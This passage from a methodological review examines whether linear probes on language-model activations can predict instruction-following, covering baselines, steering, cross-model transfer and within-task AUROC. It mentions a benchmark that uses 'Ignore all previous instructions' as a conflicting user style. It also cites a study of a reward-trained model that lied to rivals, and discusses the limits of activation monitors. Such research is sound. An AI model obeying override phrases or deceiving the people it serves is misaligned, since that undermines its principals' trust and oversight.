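| AUROC from the type alone | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| AUROC of the probe on new tasks | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

The percentages are Heo and colleagues' published pass rates. The second-to-last row is calculated from them with the formula for the best possible AUROC, using each type's pass rate as the chance of success. For LLaMA-2-7B, the overall pass rate is 0.569 and the pass rates for two random prompts differ by 0.306 on average, so the AUROC is 0.5 + 0.306/(4 × 0.569 × 0.431), or 0.81. In all four models, a lookup table of the five types' pass rates would have done at least as well as a probe with thousands of weights. This comparison assumes that the published AUROC pools all five types,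 as the design of the split suggests.

Several other results fit this explanation. The probes fell to about chance when all test prompts shared one instruction type, so that knowing the type could not help. Readings taken after the response were no better than readings taken before it, although by then any violation was already in the text. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations for the three keyword instructions, successes and failures formed visibly separate groups. But the model usually follows two of those instructions and violates the third, so the plot may be separating the instructions rather than successes from failures. The groups overlapped more when the plot included all five instruction types.

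This doesn't prove that the probes detect only the instruction type. With about 350 training examples and several thousand weights to fit, they may have learned the type imperfectly, along with some real information about adherence. Computing AUROC within one type would test this, for instance by checking whether the probe ranks résumés that avoid a forbidden word above poems that contain one. Heo and colleagues did not publish such figures for new tasks. They suggest that a probe would suit an assistant that must follow a fixed set of instructions across many tasks, and the developer of that assistant would need to know the probe's within-type accuracy.

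### Changing the activation

Their steering experiment is better evidence that the probe found something related to adherence. If D is the list of weights of a trained probe, steering replaces the activation R at the last prompt token with

$$R' = R + \alpha D,$$

where α sets the size of the push. The model then writes its response from the altered activation. Heo and colleagues applied this at the last layer to every prompt, including prompts the model already handled correctly, and compared it with pushes in random directions.

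Steering raised the success rate from 57% to 59% in LLaMA-2-7B, from 61% to 65% in LLaMA-2-13B, from 58% to 64% in Mistral and from 71% to 74% in Phi-3-mini. Steering in random directions lowered it in all four models, to between 54% and 63%. GPT-4 rated the steered responses about as high in quality as the originals. In one example, a résumé included only one of three required keywords before steering and all three afterward.

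These gains are evidence against the type explanation, because a direction that only separated easy types from hard ones would have no obvious reason to improve adherence. But the gains are small. The increase of two percentage points in LLaMA-2-7B is about ten more successes among 500 responses. The probes behind the main results were also trained on the prompts the researchers used for steering, and gains were slightly smaller when they kept the two sets apart. Steering in the opposite direction, which should have clearly reduced adherence, left Mistral at 54% and Phi-3-mini at 60%, only two or three points lower than steering in a random direction.

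Individual instructions do seem to have their own directions in a model's activations. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) computed a direction for each instruction by averaging the difference between the model's activations with and without it. The direction for "answer in JSON" made tokens such as an opening brace more likely, and the one for German did the same for German words. When the prompt left out a format instruction, adding that instruction's direction raised adherence from around 10% to around 30%.

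Such a direction represents what the prompt asked for, not whether the model will do it, because the same request can appear in a prompt that the model is about to disobey. Stolfo and colleagues built their directions without using any grades, so their success shows how easily a probe could identify the instruction type from the activations.

### Sensitivity to phrasing

Heo and colleagues also tried to work out what their direction represents. They took 20 prompts that forbid certain words and edited each in three ways. One edit swapped the task for a more familiar one, another made the instruction easier, and the last reworded the prompt while keeping its meaning. They made five versions of each edit, averaged their activations and subtracted the original prompt's activation to get a vector for how the edit moved the activation. They then measured how closely this vector pointed along the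 probe's direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

In both LLaMA-2 models, rewording the prompt aligned more closely with the direction than the other edits did. Heo and colleagues see this as one reason rewording can turn a failure into a success.

This finding complicates using the score to measure adherence. A change in the score after rewording is correct if the rewording changes whether the model follows the instruction, and an error if it doesn't. Cosine similarity cannot distinguish these cases because it compares activations without using graded responses. A researcher would need to grade the responses to the reworded prompts and check whether the pass rate rose where the score did. The experiment also covers only one instruction type, which the two models follow just 19% and 28% of the time.

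### A general probe and nine specialists

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for a shared signal across a wider range of instructions. Each of their nine tasks constrains one property of a text: character count, word count, JSON format, inclusion of a word, exclusion of a word, topic, sentiment, toxicity or formality. For each of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B), they trained a specialist probe per task and one general probe on all the tasks together. Half of the examples in each dataset satisfy the instruction and half violate it, so chance accuracy is 50%.

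The general probe's accuracy, averaged over all layers and token positions, was 68% for Gemma, 72% for Llama and 63% for Qwen. The specialist probes averaged 75%, 76% and 71%. These averages include positions before the response, where every probe was at chance, so the best probes were considerably more accurate.

The gap is modest, but even a smaller one would not show that the tasks share a signal, because the general probe had training examples from every task and could have learned a compromise between nine separate rules. Testing each specialist on tasks it was not trained on is more informative. Most transferred poorly, though some did better on related tasks. Llama's topic probe, for example, reached 78% to 87% on sentiment and word exclusion.

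To check whether two probes rely on the same information, Rocchetti and Ferrara deleted one task's information from the activations and retested the other task's probe. The deletion works by repetition. They trained a linear probe for the task, removed the part of every activation that lies along its weights, trained another probe on what was left, and continued until accuracy fell below 55%. They measured the damage to the other task's probe as

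$$\text{normalised drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - 0.5}.$$

A fall from 90% to 70% is a drop of 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, so the probe has lost half of its advantage over chance.

Most deletions did little, and their effects were often one-way. In Llama, the topic probe depended on information from the sentiment and word-exclusion tasks. Deleting what the general probe used barely affected most specialists, so the general probe had not found a component they relied on. This is stronger evidence against a common signal than the accuracy gap. However, the researchers never put the edited activations back into the model, so the experiment shows which information the probes use but not which information the model uses to write a response.

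They also compared the instruction prompts with open-ended ones that ask for nothing specific, such as "What a beautiful". For each task, they measured how large the activations were along the directions its probes had used. A signal specific to obeying instructions should be weak on open-ended text. Llama's signal was weak there for seven of the nine tasks. Qwen's was often stronger on open-ended text than on the instructions, which suggests that its probes relied on general features of language. Gemma's results fell in between. The open-ended prompts lacked the special tokens that normally mark the user's and the model's turns, so part of Llama's apparent specificity may be a response to prompt format.

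Probes also did well on many of the nine tasks very early in the network. Their accuracy on character counts, word counts, JSON and word exclusion passed 90% within the first few layers, before a model has done much processing. Shallow cues in the text might be enough to predict some of those labels, and the study has no text-only baseline.

### The dispute over timing

The two studies appear to disagree about when the signal arises. Heo and colleagues predicted success before the first word of the response. Rocchetti and Ferrara found accuracy near 50% at the tokens between the prompt and the response. Accuracy then rose sharply to between 85% and 95% once the response began, and peaked at the final token. They conclude that models monitor a constraint as they write and do not plan for it beforehand.

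Rocchetti and Ferrara explain in their appendix that they used a fixed set of texts instead of having the probed models write responses for the experiment. They took the texts from four language models and existing collections, attached them to prompts, and ran each combination through the probed model once to record its activations. They created most violations by attaching a correct response for one prompt to a different prompt. For example, a 20-word sentence written for a prompt that asked for 20 words became a failure when they paired it with a prompt that asked for five.

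A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the end of a prompt cannot depend on what follows. If the same five-word prompt precedes a correct sentence in half of the examples and a wrong one in the other half, those activations are identical in both halves, and no probe can predict which sentence follows with more than 50% accuracy. The flat accuracy before the response therefore results from how the researchers built the dataset and is not evidence about whether the model plans its response.

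In the experiment by Heo and colleagues, each model wrote its own response. Anything in the prompt that makes success more or less likely, including the instruction type, can therefore affect both the activations and the grade. The two results are compatible because one probe predicts what a model will do, while the other detects whether text already in the model's context fits the instruction.

This also helps to explain a disagreement about readings taken halfway through a response. Heo and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.58 there and suggest that the activation mostly encodes the next word. But many of their failures would not have happened by that point, such as a résumé that ends with the wrong phrase. Rocchetti and Ferrara's swapped responses are usually wrong throughout, because they were written for a different request. A movie review with the wrong sentiment is wrong from early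 on.

Probes on supplied text could still be useful, since they do the same job as a model judge. Their accuracy of 85 to 95% is close to that of the judges in *SEQUOR* on staged answers. But the swapped responses often miss the instruction by a wide margin. The required character counts were 30, 50, 100, 140, 200 and 280, so a swapped response missed its target by at least 20 characters. Real violations are often narrower, as when a model writes 52 words instead of 50.

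In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-2 models instructions such as "Given an animal, state its most typical associated color", followed by an animal's name. They copied activations from the last token of the instruction into a second run, where the prompt contained the animal but no instruction. The correct answer moved up the model's list of likely next words, so the models had formed a usable representation of the instruction before they processed the rest of the prompt. This representation, like the directions that Stolfo and colleagues found, is of the request.

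*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tested whether probes could predict a model's behaviour. The probes read the model's activations after it had processed the name of a dish and predicted which of five ingredients it would leave out. They beat the baselines by a modest margin, mostly for a minority of the ingredients. The model's own answer was more accurate than any probe. It was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. A probe that forecasts adherence should therefore also have to beat simply asking the model.

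### Why a probe does not fit another model

Each of these probes works on the model that supplied its training data. Moving one to another model usually fails immediately, because a probe needs one weight for each number in an activation, and activations differ in length between models. Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 numbers per activation, Gemma 2 2B uses 2,304 and Qwen2.5-0.5B uses 896.

A probe trained on one model can fail on another even when their activations have the same length, because numbers in the same position can mean different things. The example probe, with weights (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) and b = −0.2, gave the activation (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) a score of 0.4, or about a 60% chance of success. Another model could store the same information with the sign of the third number reversed and its later layers adjusted to match, so that it writes exactly the same text. Its activation would be (0.5, −1.0,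 −2.0), which the old probe would score as 0.2 − 0.6 − 1.0 − 0.2 = −1.6, or about a 17% chance of success.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested whether probes transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. The probes predicted which option a model would pick on multiple-choice questions and which option was correct. Their AUROC averaged 0.97 on the model they were trained on and 0.48 when they were applied unchanged to the other model, where individual results ranged from 0.20 to 0.70.

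The paper's remedy is to describe each activation by its position relative to a set of reference examples, called anchors. Every model processes the same 300 or so anchor prompts. For a new prompt with activation u and an anchor with activation v, the method computes the angle between them,

$$\arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right),$$

and the probe reads the list of 300 angles in place of the activation. The list has the same length for every model. Reversing the sign of the third number everywhere also leaves each angle unchanged, because the anchors' activations flip too. To avoid having to match layers between models, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles.

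With anchors, the average AUROC between Llama and Mistral rose from 0.48 to 0.94. The method needs no graded responses from the new model. The next table shows results for larger groups of models, for which the researchers chose the source probe by its performance on other models.

| What the probe predicts | Probe from the same model | Probe from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option, science questions | 0.99 | 0.99 |
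| Correct option, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Whether a response is unsafe, BeaverTails prompts | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct, after 128 tokens | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The maths task most resembles predicting adherence, because the label depends on what each model goes on to write. On this task, the borrowed probes kept 88% of the original probes' advantage over chance and performed as well as ordinary probes trained directly on the new model. This encouraging result suggests that different models organise information about their own success in partly similar ways.

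The failures matter more for instruction-following. The same maths probes reached an AUROC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. On TruthfulQA, probes trained on other models averaged 0.46 when applied to Llama-3.2-3B, which answered only 56% of the two-option questions correctly. Across 36 combinations of model and question set, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the AUROC of probes trained on other models was 0.98. A probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama worked well on the 70-billion version (0.95), but one from the 70-billion version was at chance on the small model (0.51). Probes trained on other models therefore tend to fail on weak models, and identifying those models in advance requires grading some of their answers.

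Another approach is to learn a mapping between two models' activations. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used such a mapping to move probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one. The transferred probes worked reasonably well on most of the eight datasets but not on those about programming code and languages, where retraining the probe fixed the problem.

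### Versions of the same model

Probes are more likely to transfer between versions of one model, because a developer normally starts from the old weights and the coordinates stay roughly in place. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models (models not yet trained as assistants). Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of the base model and to a reasoning model made by training the base model on text from DeepSeek-R1.

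The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35° in the successors. Yet the change in the probes' AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on the original type of test prompts, and from −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate collection.

A simple model shows why a large rotation can do little harm. If safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size and the direction between them turns by an angle θ, a fixed probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the clouds. A 30° rotation leaves 87% of the separation, which would lower a probe's AUROC from 0.90 to about 0.87. The measured losses for the reasoning models were smaller, with probes keeping 88 to 98% of the separation, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that the probe ignores.

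The probes' AUROC was stable between the base and reasoning models, but their predictions were not. With the standard cut-off of zero, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous when applied to the base models, and 38 to 68% when applied to the reasoning models. Because the requests were identical, a developer who used these percentages to measure the models would attribute to them a change that came from the probe.

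Harmfulness is also easier than adherence to carry over from one model version to another. A request is equally dangerous whichever model receives it, so the labels stayed the same for every version. But a new version may follow an instruction that the old one broke, and an adherence probe would then have to give a different output for the same prompt.

The similarity between versions has limits too. Stolfo and colleagues found that directions from chat models could steer the corresponding base models, sometimes better than the base models' own directions. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that base and post-trained OLMo-2 models tend to hold their instruction representations in different layers, so a probe fixed to one layer may be reading the wrong one. Fine-tuning can also make a probe less reliable, as Duan (2026) found for safety probes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*

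### Ranking models by their probes

Since a borrowed probe is risky, the obvious way to rank models is to train a separate probe for each one. But such a ranking mostly repeats the grades that went into it. Suppose the probe is an ordinary logistic regression, which chooses w and b to make the observed passes and fails as likely as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

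$$\sum_i \left(\sigma(w \cdot x_i + b) - y_i\right) = 0,$$

where σ is the sigmoid function and yᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The probe's average predicted chance of success on its training prompts therefore equals the pass rate in the grades. If output grading finds that one model passes 61% of the time and another 58%, their probes will average 0.61 and 0.58, even if neither probe can tell a success from a failure.

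The probes would add something only if they could extend the comparison to prompts that nobody has graded. In principle, they could do this for new tasks with familiar instruction types. But a lookup table of pass rates by instruction type could do it too, and would probably do it better, judging by the figures from Heo and colleagues.

Probes cannot replace output grading for new instruction types, because they transfer to those types at close to chance accuracy. Which types are tested can also determine which model ranks higher. On all five types in IFEval-simple, LLaMA-2-13B leads Mistral by 61% to 58%, but on the two hardest, forbidden words and fixed endings, Mistral leads by 32% to 23%. Grading only the other three, where LLaMA-2-13B leads by 87% to 76%, would not reveal this reversal.

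A single anchored probe for all models would put their scores on a common scale, but it would still have to satisfy Prentice's condition that equal scores mean equal chances of success in every model. AUROC can't establish this, because it compares responses from one model at a time. Bakker and Louizos found that probes worked on strong models and failed on weak ones, which is a bad sign because such a probe has different error rates for models at the top and bottom of the ranking. Their experiments did not include instruction-following. A direct test would train an anchored probe on the graded responses of several models, apply it to models left out of training, and compare its predicted pass rates with the real ones.

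## Checks on what the prompt alone gives away

A table of pass rates by instruction type predicts success at least as well as the probes of Heo and colleagues, so the probes' AUROC alone doesn't show that the activations contain more information than the table. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with a baseline of this kind in an experiment where the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, contradicts the user's request. For example, the system prompt may require JSON while the user wants plain English. A program checks which instruction the response followed.

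The benchmark has 41 pairs of conflicting instructions and uses each in both directions, so the system prompt asks for plain English as often as for JSON. The researchers wrote each side in five styles, including "Ignore all previous instructions" on the user's side, and attached the pairs to 50 ordinary questions. They also read samples of graded responses to find grading mistakes, and revised 19 of the 41 checkers. All eight models followed a single instruction at least 94% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When instructions conflicted, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged across models from 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 96%.

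The researchers trained probes on Llama's activations at the last prompt token to predict which side would win, using equal numbers of both outcomes. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A classifier given only the constraint pair, the direction and the two styles reached 0.80, so the right baseline for the probe is 0.80 rather than the chance level of 0.5. The activations remove 17 of the 20 points of error that the visible features leave, which is a large gain but much smaller than the 47 points by which the probe beats chance.

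The result also depends on the method used to set the probe's weights. A difference-of-means probe uses the direction from the average activation before user-following responses to the average before system-following ones. A mass-mean probe adjusts that direction for correlations between the numbers in an activation. The third probe is an ordinary logistic regression.

| Model | Visible features only | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
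|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The difference-of-means probe is hardly better than the visible-features baseline in Llama and no better in the other two models. Without that baseline, the probe's 0.81 would have looked like a success. Only the Llama figures are clearly forecasts, because the best results came from activations at the last token of the response for Qwen and at the first token for gpt-oss.

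The baseline of 0.80 is probably too low. The classifier gives each feature its own weight and adds the weights up, so it can't represent combinations. Suppose a model always writes plain English and always uses bulleted lists, whoever asks for them:

| System prompt asks for | User asks for | Side that wins |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | Plain English | User |
| Plain English | JSON | System |
| Bulleted list | Numbered list | System |
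| Numbered list | Bulleted list | User |

A lookup table of these four cases would predict every outcome. The additive classifier can get at most three of the four right, because swapping the two sides helps the system prompt in one pair and hurts it in the other. A stronger baseline would use the pass rate of each combination of pair, direction and styles. The benchmark has enough data for this, with 50 questions for each of 2,050 combinations. Until someone runs this baseline, the 17 points are best treated as an upper limit on what Llama's activations add to these features.

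Results for single categories of constraint, such as formatting or word choice, are another reason for caution. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained and tested mass-mean probes within one category, balanced accuracy averaged 0.68 for Qwen and 0.65 for gpt-oss, compared with 0.95 and 0.93 for the best probes on all the data. Smaller training sets may explain part of the drop, but a probe that gets much of its accuracy from telling constraints apart would show the same drop. On categories outside their training data, the probes averaged 0.50 and 0.56, which is close to chance, as in the transfer tests by Heo and colleagues.

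### Shuffled labels

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also retrained their probe after shuffling the outcomes at random, and its balanced accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498. This common control shows that the probe doesn't score well merely because it has thousands of weights or because test examples leaked into the training set.

Shuffling the outcome labels does not show that the probe detects more than the visible features, because it breaks both the outcome's link to the constraint pair and any link to the model's processing. The classifier with an accuracy of 0.80 would also fall to 0.5 on shuffled labels.

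A more informative test shuffles outcomes only among prompts with the same pair, direction and styles, so each combination keeps its pass rate. A probe that has learned only those pass rates will do as well as before, so any drop shows how much the activations add beyond them.

Training probes on shuffled labels can also show that the assumed chance level is wrong. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes to pick the best of several candidate answers. The assumed chance level was 28%, but probes trained on shuffled labels picked a best answer 33 to 42% of the time. Kirin could not find the reason and instead compared each probe with a control, the same probe trained on shuffled labels. One probe's 40% accuracy was 12 points above the assumed chance level but only 6 points above its control.

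### Several attempts at the same task

Comparing several responses to the same prompt holds the prompt's features fixed. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) does this mainly for agents that solve programming tasks. In its opening example, an agent attempts two tasks ten times each and solves one nine times and the other once. A predictor gives every attempt its task's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1, without looking at the attempt.

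The 20 attempts form 100 success-failure pairs. The predictor correctly ranks the 81 pairs that combine a success on the easy task with a failure on the hard one, and it gets one pair wrong. In each of the other 18 pairs, both attempts come from the same task, so their scores are tied and the pair counts as half. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90 overall, but 0.5 within each task.

In general, if w is the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same task,

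$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

In the example, w is 0.18. In one of the real datasets, with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, w is only 0.00068. Improving a predictor's ranking of attempts within each task from random to perfect would raise its pooled AUROC on that dataset by only 0.0003.

Pooled AUROC is nearly useless for judging whether a predictor can assess individual attempts, because a predictor can score highly from task failure rates alone. On 80,036 attempts by three Llama models, a predictor based only on how often each model failed each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Probes on the activations of two other models, taken after one to ten steps of the agent's work, had average within-task AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513, where chance is 0.5. For one of these models, a baseline using three measures of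 the attempt's length so far had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than that of the best probe, which used 2,048 inputs. This baseline was also at chance within tasks.

A null result like this could come from a broken method, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran a positive control. When they gave the probe a feature that encoded the outcome, its AUROC rose to 1.000. The data from that model rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but a weaker signal may exist.

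In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that seemed to predict from the first four tokens of a solution whether the answer would be right. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers, it was 0.496. The original study had only one solution per problem, which makes w zero, so no AUROC from that design could have shown that the probe detected anything specific to a solution.

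There is some information about individual attempts. When Bulut trained a probe after removing the average difference between problems, it reached 0.556 within problems at the 32nd token. The signal was much stronger in three of the 22 problems, and in two of those the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. Among agents, predictors that used visible behaviour improved from 0.509 after one step to 0.598 after ten. They also worked better on weak models. In a comparison of 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest, which is discouraging for monitoring leading models this way.

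Readings taken before generation always score 0.5 on this test, but they can still estimate a prompt's chance of success. Comparing prompts that have the same instruction type and wording but different tasks is the useful check on those estimates. A reading taken during or after the response has to pass the stricter same-prompt test if it will be used to choose between responses to the same prompt.

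### Classifiers that read the text

Once a model has started writing, a classifier can also use its text, without access to the activations. Kirin tested this with a small model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The model answered logic questions, and a probe on the activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the answer would be right. Kirin excluded responses that had already stated an answer by then.

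The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to its own words. But a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.641, and a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa, given the same text, reached 0.770, so the activations offered no measurable advantage here over a strong text classifier.

Kirin then added question difficulty to the baseline, using 1,164 new questions. This baseline, which combined word probabilities with simple facts about the question such as the length of the proof, had an AUROC of 0.681. The probe alone had 0.683, and the probe and baseline together had 0.734. The gain of 0.053 over the baseline has a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it may be zero. The first experiment, which left difficulty out of the baseline, had shown a gain of 0.243.

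Difficulty explained only part of the probe's accuracy. When the model answered the same question once correctly and once incorrectly, the probe gave the correct response a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. The word-frequency classifier did so in 75%, however, so the visible text contained this information too. Both seem to have detected how soon a response reached its answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong response usually reached its answer first. The probe was right in 76% of the pairs where this happened and in 52% of the rest.

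An earlier version of the experiment based its forecast on all the text before the line marked "FINAL ANSWER". When Kirin checked a large batch of responses, 56% had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the forecast could have relied on the answer itself.

Features of the response can cause the same confusion in measuring instruction-following. In *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, a companion to the IFEval-simple study, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that response length, answer quality and error severity are hard to separate in IFEval. A score that varies with length or quality can therefore be mistaken for a measure of adherence.

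On their benchmark, which controls these factors, probes reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 when the errors were easy to spot, but less than 0.60 when they were subtle. On more realistic responses, they reached 0.61 to 0.72. Subtle errors matter most if probes are to replace output grading. Almost any grader can spot a response that ignores an instruction completely, but a program can also tell 52 words from 50 every time.

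### Training labels with two meanings

A probe can classify its training data perfectly and still measure the wrong property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so training a probe only on those conversations can't teach it to distinguish the two.

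One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards to play the game, lied to rivals every time. With rivals, the probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples. It may also have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt, so its perfect score is weak evidence of what the model believes.

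Grammar can mislead a probe in the same way. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B, probes in layers 4 to 10 separated true statements of this kind from false ones almost perfectly, but they classified negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost entirely backwards. Probes in the middle layers worked well on both kinds of statement.

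An adherence probe would face this ambiguity if every keyword prompt in its training data succeeded and every forbidden-word prompt failed. "The model complied" and "the prompt asks for inclusion" would then be the same label. In IFEval-simple, the overlap between success and instruction type is large but not complete. A researcher could remove it by selecting equal numbers of successes and failures within each instruction type. A predictor given only the type would then score at chance, so any accuracy above chance would have to come from something else.

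Retraining a probe for each condition also makes results harder to interpret. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and trained a new probe on each one's conversations with allies. The probes' AUROC with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation of the truth. A single probe, trained on a reference prompt and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 prompts. For one prompt, the retrained and the unchanged probe both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 with rivals. Someone who compares models, or versions of one model, using a separate probe for each could mistake a difference between the probes for a difference in behaviour.

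### Why a good probe may be a poor lever

Heo and colleagues supported their probe by showing that shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction slightly raised adherence. Balp-Straffon and colleagues got a much larger effect, but not from their most accurate probe.

They steered Llama on four of the 41 pairs, such as present against past tense. Without steering, 13.2% of the usable responses followed the system prompt. Of the directions they tried at layer 12, the mass-mean direction separated the outcomes best, but steering along it raised the figure only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. They then trained a logistic regression probe for each pair, and steering along the average of the four probe directions raised the figure to 53.0%.

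No single probe could do this. At a strength where the average direction gave 39.5%, the four individual directions gave 11% to 26%. A likely reason is that each probe mixes something common to all conflicts with features specific to its own pair, and averaging dilutes the specific ones.

Even the best direction worked unevenly, with almost no effect when the system prompt asked for JSON and the user asked for plain English. Some apparent successes were grading errors. One steered response began, "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money", and the checker accepted it as present tense because it contained no past-tense verbs.

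The paper describes its three main probes as equally accurate, although their balanced accuracies range from 0.81 to 0.97. The probes' directions are very different. The average absolute cosine similarity is 0.30 between mass-mean and logistic regression, 0.07 between logistic regression and difference of means, and 0.02 between difference of means and mass-mean. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would average about 0.01. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical question answering, also found that two methods produced different directions but classified about equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%.

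An activation with two numbers is enough to show how this happens. Let s be +1 if the system prompt will win and −1 if the user will, and let n be unrelated variation with an average of zero and a variance of 1, such as the topic of the question. Suppose the model stores

$$x_1 = s + 10n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

The averages for the two outcomes differ only in x₁, so the difference-of-means direction is (1, 0). It predicts poorly because 10n obscures s. The best probe has weights (1, −10), since x₁ − 10x₂ = s. The cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.10. Adding the best probe's weights to an activation mostly changes x₂, which stores the topic and has nothing to do with who wins.

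Neuroscientists face the same problem when they interpret classifiers of brain activity. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses a correction by Haufe and colleagues, which multiplies the weights w by the covariance matrix of the inputs:

$$a = \Sigma_X w.$$

In the example, x₁ has a variance of 101, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 10. The first entry of a is 101 − 10 × 10 = 1 and the second is 10 − 10 × 1 = 0. The result, (1, 0), is the direction in which the activation differs between the outcomes. This reasoning suggests trying the difference-of-means direction for steering, but Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

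Steering can also fail because of the layer where it is applied. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found concepts that were present in a layer's activations but not yet in a form that would change the next word, and steering there had no effect. How well a concept lined up with the output predicted how well steering worked, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes directions that steer a model with over 90% accuracy but turn into incoherent words when a standard tool translates them into the model's vocabulary.

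Steering is therefore weak evidence about a probe's value as a measure. A word counter grades perfectly without influencing the model, so failed steering does not disqualify a probe. Kirin's probe kept its within-question accuracy even though every attempt to improve the model's answers with such directions failed. Successful steering is more informative, but only about the direction used. The increase to 53.0% came from a different vector than the probe with 0.97 accuracy, so it doesn't validate that probe.

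### What a claim of replacement should report

The baseline should be as strong as the visible information allows. For predictions made before the response, it should use pass rates for every combination of instruction type and wording, and a text classifier that reads the whole prompt. For predictions made during the response, the classifier should also read everything written so far. The reported result should be the internal signals' gain over this baseline, with a confidence interval.

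Combining the probe with the baseline can hide a real gain if the surface features get too little weight. In earlier versions of Kirin's work, a compression step gave them almost no weight next to 24,576 numbers from the activations, so the combined predictor scored the same as the probe alone. On the 1,164 new questions, this flaw would have shrunk the gain from 0.053 to 0.002.

Pooled accuracy should appear alongside the results within each instruction type, on types left out of training, and after shuffling labels within types. Rewording instructions changed the scores of Heo and colleagues' probes, so the test should also include several wordings of each instruction. If accuracy is low, a positive control can show whether the method would have found a signal if there were one.

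A reading must be taken at a point that can be identified without knowing when the response will end. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested a published monitor after 25% of each attempt, a point that can't be identified until the attempt is over, and its AUROC was 0.63. When they instead stopped each attempt after a fixed number of steps, the AUROC fell to 0.57. A probe read halfway through a response has the same problem if length is related to success, as it is for any instruction about word count.

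For readings taken during or after the response, a study also needs many graded responses to the same prompts. If each prompt has P passes and F failures, a useless predictor's within-prompt AUROC over K prompts will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{P+F+1}{12\,P\,F\,K}}.$$

With five passes and five failures on each of 100 prompts, the standard error of the average within-prompt AUROC is about 0.019. By the rule of thumb in Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' paper, such a study could reliably detect an AUROC of about 0.55 or more.

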